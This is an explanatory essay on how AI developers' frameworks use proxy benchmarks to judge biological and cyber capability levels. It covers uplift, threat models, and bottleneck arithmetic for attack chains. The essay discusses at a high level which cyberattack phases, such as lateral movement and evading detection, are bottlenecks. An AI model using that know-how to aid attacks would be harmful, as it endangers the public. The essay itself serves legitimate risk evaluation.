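# Why proxy benchmarks do not by themselves set an AI developer's cyber or biological capability level

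## Capability levels and the tests that stand in for them

A capability framework is a set of rules, published by an AI developer, that specifies which safeguards the developer's models need if they have certain dangerous abilities. The rules define capability levels, each with a name and a written description of something a model could do or help a person do. One level might cover a model that helps people with a basic science education make a known biological weapon, and another might cover a model that attacks well-defended computer systems without human direction. Once the developer concludes that a model has reached a level, the developer must apply that level's safeguards.

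It is hard to establish that a model has reached a capability level, because no developer can let a model help build a weapon to find out whether it can. Developers instead use substitutes such as exam questions about virology, hacking puzzles, and attacks on simulated networks. The scores count correct answers or finished exercises, whereas a capability level describes what a person using the model, or the model acting alone, could do in the real world.

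### What a level sets in motion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. A High model must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it, and suitable security controls while it is still in development. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI means to release it. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it has specified what protections would be good enough.

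On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had met the Critical level for cybersecurity, making it the first OpenAI model to carry the Critical label. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring safeguards at about 20 per cent.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began with a similar design. Anthropic (2026) describes its original commitments as "if-then" commitments, meaning that if a model passed a certain level, stricter safeguards would apply. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ties safeguards to levels less strictly. For each level, it lists what Anthropic plans to do itself and, in a separate column, what the company thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the second column on its own. Two developers can therefore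 have different obligations after the same finding about a model.

METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first one that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version, Anthropic promised to pause development if adequate protections were not ready before the next level. Sixteen companies promised frameworks at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve that had published one, nine of them with capability thresholds. Legislators then built on the practice. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and explain how they assess their thresholds, and New York and the European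 Union have rules of their own. OpenAI (2026) has since issued a second document to show how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements, though the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. Anthropic released version 3.4 of its policy in July 2026, and in August Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework.

### Why developers test on substitutes

A direct test of a biological capability level would be to give novices a model and see whether they produced a weapon. Running that test would be a crime, and a positive result would be the harm the framework is meant to prevent. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends substitute tests for weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation on ethical and security grounds. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, also cites legal limits.

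Direct tests take many people and a lot of time even when the danger is removed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) used safer laboratory tasks that model the steps of making a virus, and still needed 153 participants and 39 four-hour sessions spread over eight weeks. Anthropic, which has supported a laboratory trial of this kind, found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Even if ethics and money were no obstacle, one real attempt would teach a tester little, because the levels concern what a model makes more likely across everyone who might try.

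A proxy task is a safe task that a tester uses in place of a harmful one. A proxy benchmark is a fixed set of these tasks with a scoring rule. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), for example, Meta describes private tests of laboratory workflows that map to harmful biological agents or to deliberate stand-ins for them, and says that its suite does not cover every ability that could matter in real use. Whether a task is a good proxy depends on the threat model, which is a stated account of who would cause the harm, by what steps and with what resources.

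OpenAI starts with automated tests of this sort. For each test, it chooses in advance an "indicative threshold", a score at which a model *may* have reached a level. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The committee can find that the model has reached the level, find that it has not, or ask for what OpenAI calls deep dives, such as probing by human experts, outside evaluations or laboratory studies. The committee bases its finding on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. OpenAI publishes part of this in the system card, a report on tests and safeguards released with the model.

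Under OpenAI's written rules, a score does not set the level. The same may be true even of a framework that relies heavily on numbers. METR singles out xAI and Magic, a developer of coding models, for their heavy emphasis on quantitative benchmarks. But under Magic's policy, reaching 50 per cent accuracy on a coding benchmark only obliges the company to bring in a full set of tests for dangerous abilities. What must a developer add to a score before it supports any conclusion about a level?

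### The links between a score and a level

If a model correctly answers 80 out of 100 questions about why laboratory procedures fail, an evaluator who wants to assign a capability level from that score has to argue that the score reflects a skill, that the skill would help some particular actor, that the help would lead to harm, and that the level describes harm of this kind and size. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

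The model's score of 80 may not measure its skill at diagnosing faults, because it may have seen the questions in its training data or picked answers by eliminating implausible options. A model that refuses hazardous questions can also score well below its real ability, which is why the Frontier Model Forum advises testers to check whether a low score reflects refusals. An evaluator can investigate these problems with fairly little effort by using fresh questions, open-ended answers and a version of the model that seldom refuses.

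Help to an actor is harder to establish, because a benchmark usually tests the model alone. Hong and colleagues point out that current biology benchmarks omit hands-on skill and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people mostly learn by doing. The benchmarks also do not show whether a novice could get expert-level answers from the model and act on them through a long piece of work. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Suppose 10 of 100 novices finish a laboratory task with a search engine alone, and 15 of 100 finish it with the model as well. The uplift is five percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. Nobody could work out either figure from the model's score of 80, because that test involved no novices and no comparison group. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting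 questions in their own specialities, but METR (2026) still described it as unclear whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory work otherwise beyond them.

An attacker who gets help from a model still needs materials, equipment and the intention to go through with it, which have little to do with the model. The Frontier Model Forum notes that benchmarks test tasks in isolation and do not account for obstacles such as restricted access to hazardous materials. It suggests combining measured uplift with the number of potential actors, the likelihood that they would try, and their chance of success in real conditions. Tests of a model cannot measure how many potential actors there are or how likely they are to try.

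The last step is to decide whether an estimated rise in risk is large enough to meet a level's definition. This takes judgment because the definitions use words such as "significantly" and "meaningful". After more than two years of working with its own levels, Anthropic called them "far more ambiguous" than it had anticipated.

Some rough arithmetic shows how the doubts add up. Say an evaluator is 80 per cent confident of each of the four links, given that the earlier ones hold. The confidence that the whole chain holds is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent, although no single link looks weak. A better benchmark that made the first link certain would raise the figure only to 51 per cent. (The remainder is not a probability that the model is safe. The model might enable the same harm by a route that the questions never touched.)

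### When a sound test does not support the claim

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, published with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, the biochemist Batalis (2026) argues that AI safety evaluations are experiments and that people should interpret them as carefully as other experiments. She borrows two questions from the journal clubs of her graduate training, where scientists critique papers: what did the experiment actually measure, and what claims does that measurement support?

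Her laboratory example is the Western blot, a technique that shows how much of a given protein a sample contains. Researchers treat some cells, run the blot and find less of the protein than in untreated cells. They want to conclude that the treatment suppresses production of the protein, but the cells might be making as much as before and breaking it down faster. The blot measured the amount of protein correctly, but it doesn't show why the amount is lower. A few further experiments could distinguish the two explanations.

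Batalis finds the same gap in biology tests for AI. Evidence that a model can spot errors that testers planted in a published laboratory protocol is not direct evidence that it can help a user whose experiment has failed. In the test, the error is in the text, and the grader knows which line is wrong. A user with a failed experiment may have followed a good protocol. The cause could be a spoiled ingredient, a badly set machine or poor technique, and the user may not mention it because they haven't noticed it. The model would have to ask for the right observations, and the user would then have to carry out its advice.

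A test's format can create a similar gap between the score and the ability it stands in for. Batalis asks her readers to name the capital of Laos from memory, then offers them London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Both versions give some evidence of how well a person knows geography, but someone who couldn't recall the name can still pick it from the list. A person can also pass a driving test and still drive badly.

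She says explicitly that she is not criticizing the evaluations. A test can be well designed, carefully run and informative about the conditions it was built for, and still not support the broader claim a reader wants to draw from it. Arguments about benchmarks often confuse the quality of a test with what its results support. A developer who shows that a benchmark is rigorous has not answered a critic who doubts what it implies about weapons, though that doubt is no reason to discard the benchmark.

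One reply is that a proxy can be informative without measuring the harmful task directly. Batalis grants that finding planted errors and rescuing real experiments may overlap as abilities. If models that do well at the first reliably do well at the second, the test that is easier to run is a good guide to the other. Researchers can measure this overlap. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes that they place tasks on a common scale of similarity and show that results on the proxy predict results on nearby tasks before extending the findings to more distant ones. Its example of a passing standard is an R² above 0.25 on data not used to fit the prediction. That is a modest bar, since a proxy could pass while leaving almost three quarters of the variation in the other task unexplained. Whatever the standard, researchers can check the prediction only against tasks they are able to run, so the final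 step to the harmful task remains an extrapolation.

SecureBio, whose biology evaluations appear in model reports or risk frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, calls it an open question how benchmark performance translates into real-world risk. A SecureBio speaker says in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that a single evaluation aims to measure one specific capability, and that the organisation combines several into a suite. A suite usefully covers more skills, but it does not show what a novice would do with them.

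*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually fail to explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate that a model is safe. Ho and Berg (2025) took up the question in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, after Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections as a "precautionary and provisional" measure.

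Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer use those tests to argue strongly that the risk is low. It added that the results do not make a strong case that the risk is high either. In its July policy, Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

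OpenAI's handling of Astra gives some idea of what a developer considers in practice besides benchmark scores. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI concluded from internal evaluations and expert assessments only that it could not rule out the Critical level. Twenty-five days later, after more evidence and additional evaluations, it said it believed Astra had reached that level.

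## Reading what a capability level requires

OpenAI judged Astra against definitions it had written in April 2025, when it considered none of its models able to pose a severe biological or cyber risk, even without safeguards. At that time, it expected to update the Preparedness Framework again before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, after OpenAI's first warning about Astra, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still promised an update. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had added a safety review at each stage between training and release. These reviews add to the company's obligations, but the definitions of High and Critical still date from April 2025.

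### OpenAI's definitions

Under OpenAI's definition, a model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", enough for them to create known biological or chemical threats. By novices, OpenAI means people with a basic relevant technical background, not complete beginners. OpenAI counts assistance as counterfactual if it lets a person do more than they could have done with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT came out.

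The choice of baseline can change the measured uplift a lot. Suppose 5 of 100 novices can finish a task with the tools of 2021, 12 can finish it with whatever is publicly available today, and 15 can finish it with a new model. The model triples the success rate compared with 2021 but raises it by only a quarter compared with today's tools. Amazon's cyber threshold, which appears in Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), compares a model with other publicly available research and tools. Under a rule like this, each new model looks less dangerous as public tools improve. Under OpenAI's rule, a trial whose control group uses current chatbots will understate the uplift.

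A model reaches the Critical level for biology if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's top category. It also reaches Critical if, once connected to laboratory tools, it can complete the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat without human involvement. OpenAI reserves Critical for qualitatively new ways of causing severe harm, whereas High covers a significant increase in existing ones. A model therefore doesn't approach Critical just by scoring higher on the tests for High. It could answer every question a novice might ask about known agents and still be unable to help an expert develop a new one.

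The category also includes chemical weapons, but OpenAI uses biological evaluations as the indicators for the whole category because biological threats can be more severe. A model that was unusually good at chemistry but mediocre at biology could therefore appear further from the capability level than it was.

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets (those with sensible defences) or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. A model is Critical if, with tools and without human intervention, it can build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened, real-world critical systems. Zero-day exploits use flaws unknown to the software's maintainers. A model is also Critical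 if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI's public summary of the Critical level is looser than its definition. When OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical, it said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". A model that needed an occasional hint would fit that summary but would not strictly meet the definition's requirement to work "without human intervention". The summary also leaves out the requirement about severity levels. Anyone checking the decision should therefore compare the evidence with the definition.

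OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for Californian and European law, has its own set of three tiers. Tiers 2 and 3 repeat most of the wording of High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework. However, Tier 2 for cyber specifies that "small organizations" benefit, while the Preparedness Framework doesn't mention any particular attacker at High. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers much smaller harms than the Preparedness Framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

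### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind's cyber definition is much shorter. As of January 2026, a model reached "cyber uplift level 1" if its help with high-impact cyberattacks was sufficient for "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Suppose attackers try an attack 10 times a year, each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, and each success would do $50 billion of damage. The expected harm is 10 × 0.01 × $50 billion, or $5 billion a year. If a model raises the chance of success to 2 per cent, it adds another $5 billion a year. A hacking benchmark could help an evaluator estimate only one of these figures, the change in the chance of success. The evaluator would also have to decide whether $5 billion is "severe".

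Five versions of Anthropic's policy took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. In version 3.3, in May, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to better match the threat model the company was concerned about. A finding under version 3.2 therefore means something somewhat different from a finding under 3.3, even if the model and the scores are identical.

GovAI's account of version 3.0 describes thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes sabotage, and automated research and development. At the chemical and biological thresholds, Anthropic commits to at least its ASL-3 protections, which include automated filters, access controls and security controls, whatever its competitors do. GovAI describes no threshold for cyberattacks, so Anthropic appears to have no formal cyber level. Before version 3.0, Anthropic did have wording about the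 ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". A strong hacking score could still worry Anthropic and lead it to add safeguards, but without a formal level, the score would have no written definition to meet.

### Five parts of a definition

Most of these definitions cover some of the same five questions, and comparing the answers side by side makes it easier to see what a test result is missing.

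| Level | Who gets help? | To do what? | How much help? | How much human guidance? | Against what targets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, High | Novices with a basic technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | "Meaningful", compared with 2021 tools | The novice does the work | Not specified |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Develop a new threat, or complete the full making of a regulated or new one | Enough to make it possible | An expert's, or none | Not specified |
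| OpenAI, cyber, High | Not specified | Scale up cyber operations | Removes existing bottlenecks | Little, since the examples involve automation | "Reasonably hardened" systems, in one of the two examples |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Nobody in particular | Build zero-day exploits, or devise and run new attacks | No comparison | None, or only a high-level goal | Many hardened critical systems, or hardened targets |
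| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Not specified | High-impact cyberattacks | Enough for extra expected harm at severe scale | Not specified | Not specified |
| Anthropic, cyber wording before version 3.0 | Not specified | Sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks | "Significantly enhance or automate" | Not specified | Not specified |
| What a benchmark score can tell an evaluator | Almost nothing, as no users take part | Whether the model can do the parts in the test | Nothing without a comparison group | Something, if the model works alone | Something, for targets like those in the test |

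As the table shows, OpenAI's High level for biology is about uplift to novices, whereas its Critical level for cybersecurity is about what the model can do by itself, so a test of the model alone is much closer to the cybersecurity definition. Breaking into one hardened system is important evidence, but the definition requires "many" such systems and exploits "of all severity levels", and OpenAI does not put a number on "many".

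OpenAI also considers measurability when it decides which levels to have. It tracks a type of harm under the framework only if it can build or adopt evaluations that closely follow the potential for that harm. Nuclear weapons are now in a separate research category, and one of the reasons OpenAI gives is that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones, so the lack of a nuclear level doesn't mean it considers the harm small.

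### What companies agree on in cybersecurity

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported an "emerging consensus" among its member firms on two core cyber thresholds. A model crosses the first if it significantly helps people with little cybersecurity expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second if it can run an attack from start to finish without human intervention. The Forum added that nearly every company treats the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major marker, and that several specify well-protected targets.

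The definitions that the Forum reproduces from six companies support only part of this. Five of the six refer to finding new vulnerabilities or zero-days, and Google DeepMind's single line is the exception. But only Amazon and Microsoft describe the attacker who gets the help. Amazon's is "moderately skilled", with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations, while Microsoft's definitions range from low-skilled actors to well-resourced experts. Meta defines its levels by outcomes, such as the automated compromise of a fully patched corporate network, and doesn't say who would be behind the attack. So there is fairly good agreement about what a dangerous model could do and much less about whom it would have to help. (The table is a selection, and the full frameworks may say more.)

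Shared labels can hide these differences. Microsoft rates a model High if it gives a low-to-medium skilled actor meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks. OpenAI can rate a model High because it automates operations, regardless of who uses it. A model that can help beginners but cannot complete an attack alone might therefore be High at Microsoft and below High at OpenAI. A reader who compares only the labels in two companies' announcements could easily conclude that their models are equally dangerous, even when the companies have found different capabilities.

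The Forum accepts that developers have to judge for themselves what counts as "significant" uplift. It also found limited agreement on what counts as security "best practice", which determines whether a target is well protected. Companies have not settled whether to worry more about a small amount of help to a very large number of novices or a large amount of help to one capable attacker. Suppose a model gives each of 10,000 novices an extra 0.1 per cent chance of a successful attack, and gives one skilled group an extra 50 per cent chance. The novices would account for 10 extra attacks on average and the group for half an attack, but the group's attack might do far more damage, so either case could count as "significant uplift".

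The Forum says a single evaluation is unlikely to show unequivocally that a model has crossed a cyber threshold. It recommends combining several evaluations with other sources of evidence, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination is enough.

### Rules with scores in them

A developer can instead put benchmark scores in the rule itself. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for companies whose models are well behind the leading ones. A company that adopts it sets a maximum score for each benchmark, and its models must stay below every maximum. The example benchmarks include four tests of general ability, two on laboratory protocols, one on finding software vulnerabilities and one on programming. The company must also avoid special training on chemical or biological data.

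If a model exceeds even one threshold, the company must begin much more thorough testing. To be cautious, the template puts the thresholds for the hazard-related tests well below the scores of human experts and of strong models from 2024. On one of the laboratory tests, BioLP-Bench, the average expert scored 38.4 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 20 per cent, so a company might set the threshold at 15 per cent.

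This will produce false alarms. If a harmless model had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding each of the eight scores, and the tests were independent, it would have a 57 per cent chance of exceeding at least one (1 − 0.9⁸). Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so the real figure would be lower. A false alarm also does fairly little harm, because it leads to more testing and doesn't by itself stop a release.

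The template describes simple benchmarks as "only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities". Its numerical thresholds determine when a company has to examine a model more closely, much like the coding score in Magic's policy. The dangerous capabilities themselves are defined in words, and the template leaves blanks for the company's own definitions of chemical and biological weapons assistance and advanced cyberoffence. One test it suggests for the biological definition is an uplift trial, in which people without the relevant expertise attempt safe tasks with and without the model.

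### One result under three frameworks

Suppose a new model beats 90 per cent of experts on a set of new questions about why laboratory procedures fail. The model didn't refuse any of the questions, and the result is sound.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the question is whether novices could use this advice to create a known threat. The score is probably above whatever indicative threshold OpenAI has set, so its Safety Advisory Group might declare the model High straight away or might ask for more evidence, such as a laboratory study. Either decision would be consistent with the score, because troubleshooting appears in the examples for two of OpenAI's tiers. A Tier 1 model "troubleshoots common failure modes without prompting", while a Tier 2 model provides information that enables "accurate and successful troubleshooting" and would be hard for a non-specialist to find. A model at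 either tier could do well on the questions.

The same result is weak evidence about Anthropic's separate threshold for novel weapons, because the questions are about existing procedures, and diagnosing a fault in one is a different skill from helping to design something new. If Anthropic already applies its ASL-3 protections to the model, the score might not change anything.

A company using the METR template has to start the thorough tests at once if the questions are one of the benchmarks in its rule. The pass mark is well below expert performance, so a model that beats nine out of ten experts must have exceeded it. The three answers are compatible because OpenAI is asking about novices and known threats, Anthropic is asking about novel weapons, and the template's rule concerns whether a benchmark still gives any reassurance.

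### Numbers or words

The best argument for numerical rules is that a company commits itself before it knows the result. If the rule is 15 per cent and the model scores 22, an executive who wants to release the model can't argue that 22 isn't "meaningful". Outsiders can also check the decision if the benchmark is public, whereas verbal rules often leave them little to check. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the 2025 framework does not discuss the details of OpenAI's capability evaluations. The framework's definitions of High and Critical also contain no scores.

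A company can still manipulate a numerical threshold more easily than it might seem, by setting an easy pass mark at the start or by testing the model with poor tools and recording a low score. The METR template also lets companies change the scores and benchmarks later, but a committee must approve any update at least two weeks ahead, and the company must publish the change and keep a log of past versions. These requirements wouldn't prevent a company from weakening its rule, but they would let people see that it had.

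A more serious problem is that the template's example marks are based on models from 2024. Once a company's models have passed those marks, the company can't use them to tell a slightly dangerous model from a very dangerous one. OpenAI's definition of Critical doesn't go out of date in this way. Even if a model scored 100 per cent on every current hacking benchmark, evaluators could still sensibly ask whether it could build zero-day exploits for many hardened systems without help.

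OpenAI itself now wants a numerical measure for some purposes. On 30 November 2026, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company proposed industry-wide capability limits that would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. It argued that a company that slows down for safety loses ground unless its rivals face the same standard. A common standard needs a measure that means the same thing at every company, and a phrase like "meaningful assistance" is unlikely to provide one.

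Perplexity may not provide one either. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), drawing on TechCrunch's coverage, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The values OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Because perplexity measures general ability, it also can't show whether a model would help a novice make a weapon, though it might signal that a company should test the model more closely.

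It seems better to define a dangerous capability in words and use benchmark scores to decide when to investigate it. The METR template has a sensible way to connect the two. For each definition, a company publishes a score below which it is confident that a model lacks the capability, and another that it would expect from a model that has it. If these are 30 and 70 per cent, a model that scores 20 per cent needs no further tests for that capability, one that scores 80 per cent is a serious concern, and a score of 50 per cent means the company needs better evidence. The company would have to justify both figures, and the upper one is especially difficult because the company needs some idea of how a model that really could help a novice make a weapon would score on the test.

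## Choosing tasks to stand in for a harm

A dangerous model's score would depend on which tasks are in the test, so a tester has to choose the tasks before anyone can set a sensible pass mark. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) suggests starting from the decision the test is meant to inform. Next, the tester writes down a threat model, narrows it to a specific scenario, works out which abilities the attacker lacks, and only then looks for safe tasks that need those abilities.

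### From a threat model to a task

In Gekker and colleagues' running example, an official has to decide whether to allow the release of a model that might help software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. The official is responsible for one state and is thinking about the coming year. If the state has no nuclear plants, the testers can drop any scenario that involves one. The official is also worried about insiders, meaning developers who already work at the site.

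Insiders can already program and already know the site, so a model that helps them program or research the target adds little. They find it harder to move from one computer to more important machines on the same network while still being able to run malicious code. Gekker and colleagues pick this as the critical capability. Their example threshold is that the model's code spreads through the network and causes damage in 10 per cent of attempts, when tested against the security products that such sites must have.

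An outside attacker would first have to research the target and break in, so a test of those skills would matter much more than it would for an insider. Because the bottleneck depends on who the attacker is, a benchmark that is a good proxy for one threat model may be nearly useless for another.

The tester should also record what the chosen tasks leave out. A simulated network can show whether the malicious code spreads, but not whether a colleague would notice the insider behaving oddly or whether the insider would go through with the attack.

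Biological threat models have longer gaps between the tested tasks and the harm. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, describe a typical chain in which someone forms an intention, develops an idea, turns it into biological data, makes a living agent, grows and tests it, and releases it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assigns its test of hazardous biological knowledge mainly to the stages of ideas and design, which makes it easy to see what the test omits. Even if a model answered every question correctly, the tester would learn almost nothing about the laboratory stages. Researchers can study some of those stages with harmless organisms, as Hong and colleagues did.

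### The bottleneck arithmetic

Suppose the insider's attack has five steps and that, without a model, the insider has a 0.9 chance of planning the attack, 0.9 of getting the right login, 0.5 of writing the malicious code, 0.1 of moving through the network unnoticed, and 0.5 of doing lasting damage. If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5, or about 2 per cent.

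One model raises the chance of writing the code from 0.5 to 0.9, which raises the attack's success rate from 2 to 3.6 per cent, a 1.8-fold increase. Another model doesn't help with the code but raises the chance of moving unnoticed from 0.1 to 0.5. The attack then succeeds about 10 per cent of the time, five times as often as before. Both models add 40 percentage points to a single step, and benchmarks for those steps might show the same gain. A tester can't interpret the gain without knowing where the step comes in the attack and how often people fail at it.

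Help with an easy step can raise the overall chance of success only slightly. Insiders already manage the planning nine times out of ten, so even perfect planning would raise the overall chance by only a ninth. Once a model has dealt with the bottleneck, the tester needs to look at other steps. With the second model, coding, moving through the network and doing damage each have a 0.5 chance of success, so further improvement on the network test matters no more than improvement in the other two steps.

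This calculation is a good way to choose tasks but a poor estimate of real risk. Its first weakness is that it assumes the steps are independent. Suppose that the 10 in 100 insiders who can move unnoticed are the most able, and that 90 per cent of them could also do lasting damage. If the average for all 100 is still 50 per cent, only about 46 per cent of the other 90 could do such damage. A model that helps 40 of those weaker insiders move unnoticed then makes the attack about three times as likely to succeed, rather than five, because they fail at the next step more often than the first 10 do.

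People also retry. An insider with a one-in-ten chance of moving unnoticed has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A model that raises the chance per attempt to one in two makes success over ten attempts almost certain, but that is only about one and a half times as likely as before. So the model matters less if retrying is easy, and more if each failure takes weeks or sets off an alarm. A benchmark that gives the model one attempt at each task doesn't measure how much a failure would set the attacker back.

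The third problem is that one model may help at several steps. If it adds 20 percentage points each to the chances of success at coding, moving unnoticed and doing damage, those chances become 0.7, 0.3 and 0.7. The attack then succeeds almost six times as often as before, a bigger increase than from a 40-point gain at the bottleneck alone. A tester looking at the three benchmarks separately might describe each gain as modest.

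So far, the probabilities have mostly come from expert judgement. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) examined a single step, a cybercrime group's attempt to develop and deploy malware. The researchers showed security experts the hardest task that an imaginary model could solve on the hacking benchmark Cybench, and asked how likely the group would be to succeed with that model's help. They then repeated the question with harder tasks, which gave a rough conversion from benchmark performance to probability.

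Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the approach to nine complete scenarios. They estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each would make in a year, the chance of success and the damage from each success. In seven of the nine scenarios, they estimated that the AI systems of the time increased the total risk, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. A tester who considers only the chance of success could therefore miss much of the added risk. But the nine experts consulted on one scenario disagreed much more about the effect on numbers of attackers and attempts than about probabilities, and they disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions, which seems right, though the figures show where experts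 disagree.

### Google DeepMind's attack chains

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a more data-driven way to find the bottlenecks. The team started with over 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from more than 20 countries, and Google's wider records of security incidents. They chose seven patterns of attack that were common, did serious damage or seemed likely to benefit from AI: phishing, malware, denial of service, intercepting communications, two ways of attacking websites, and zero-day attacks.

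To check which parts of an attack are hard, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten offensive security experts at Google about thirteen major attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. The experts estimated how many days and how much money each phase would take if a security expert of median skill at Google tried to repeat the attack without AI. The researchers counted a phase as a bottleneck if it took at least 10 per cent of the total resources.

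| Phase | What the attacker does | Average share of resources | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 19% | 7 |
| Weaponization | Prepares malicious code and other tools | 36% | 9 |
| Delivery | Gets them to the target | 8% | 4 |
| Exploitation | Uses a weakness to get in | 10% | 4 |
| Installation | Sets up lasting access | 3% | 2 |
| Command and control | Directs the compromised machines | 6% | 3 |
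| Actions on objectives | Steals data or does damage | 18% | 5 |

The SolarWinds attack has a large effect on the last row. Without it, the share falls to 11 per cent.

Rodriguez and colleagues then took 50 hacking challenges from Pattern Labs, the organisation where Gekker and colleagues work, and made sure that each one tested at least one bottleneck skill. The challenges were private, which reduced the risk that a model had seen the answers in training. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of the 50, and judged that it could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. That result is now only of historical interest, because about a year and a half later OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its Critical level.

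Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025), in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, say that existing tests often overlook how attackers avoid detection and keep their access to a system, although AI could be particularly effective there. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in that area, with a success rate of 40 per cent on operational security challenges, compared with about 6 per cent on exploiting vulnerabilities.

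How worrying this is depends on how a tester defines a bottleneck. Rodriguez and colleagues place these stealth skills mainly in installation and in command and control, which together took less than 10 per cent of the resources. If a model halved the cost of both phases, the whole attack would be only about 5 per cent cheaper, whereas halving the cost of weaponization would save 18 per cent. But most attacks can still fail in a phase that uses few resources. In the insider example, moving through the network unnoticed might take only an afternoon, but nine out of ten insiders would still get caught. The experts also estimated the costs of attacks that had mostly succeeded, so their estimates can't show where failed attacks went wrong.

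The choice of a Google security expert as the imagined attacker matters too. A beginner might spend months on something an expert finishes in a day, so the shares could be very different for a threat model about novices. Records of past attempts mainly cover what attackers tried with the AI they had at the time. Rodriguez and colleagues plan to keep updating their attack patterns for this reason, but they can only add an attack after somebody has thought of it.

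### What a safety case has to assume

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) makes it much easier to see how a conclusion depends on the choice of tasks. A safety case, already used in the nuclear, rail and aviation industries, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The template covers the simplest such argument for an AI model, which is that the model isn't capable enough to cause the harm even without safeguards.

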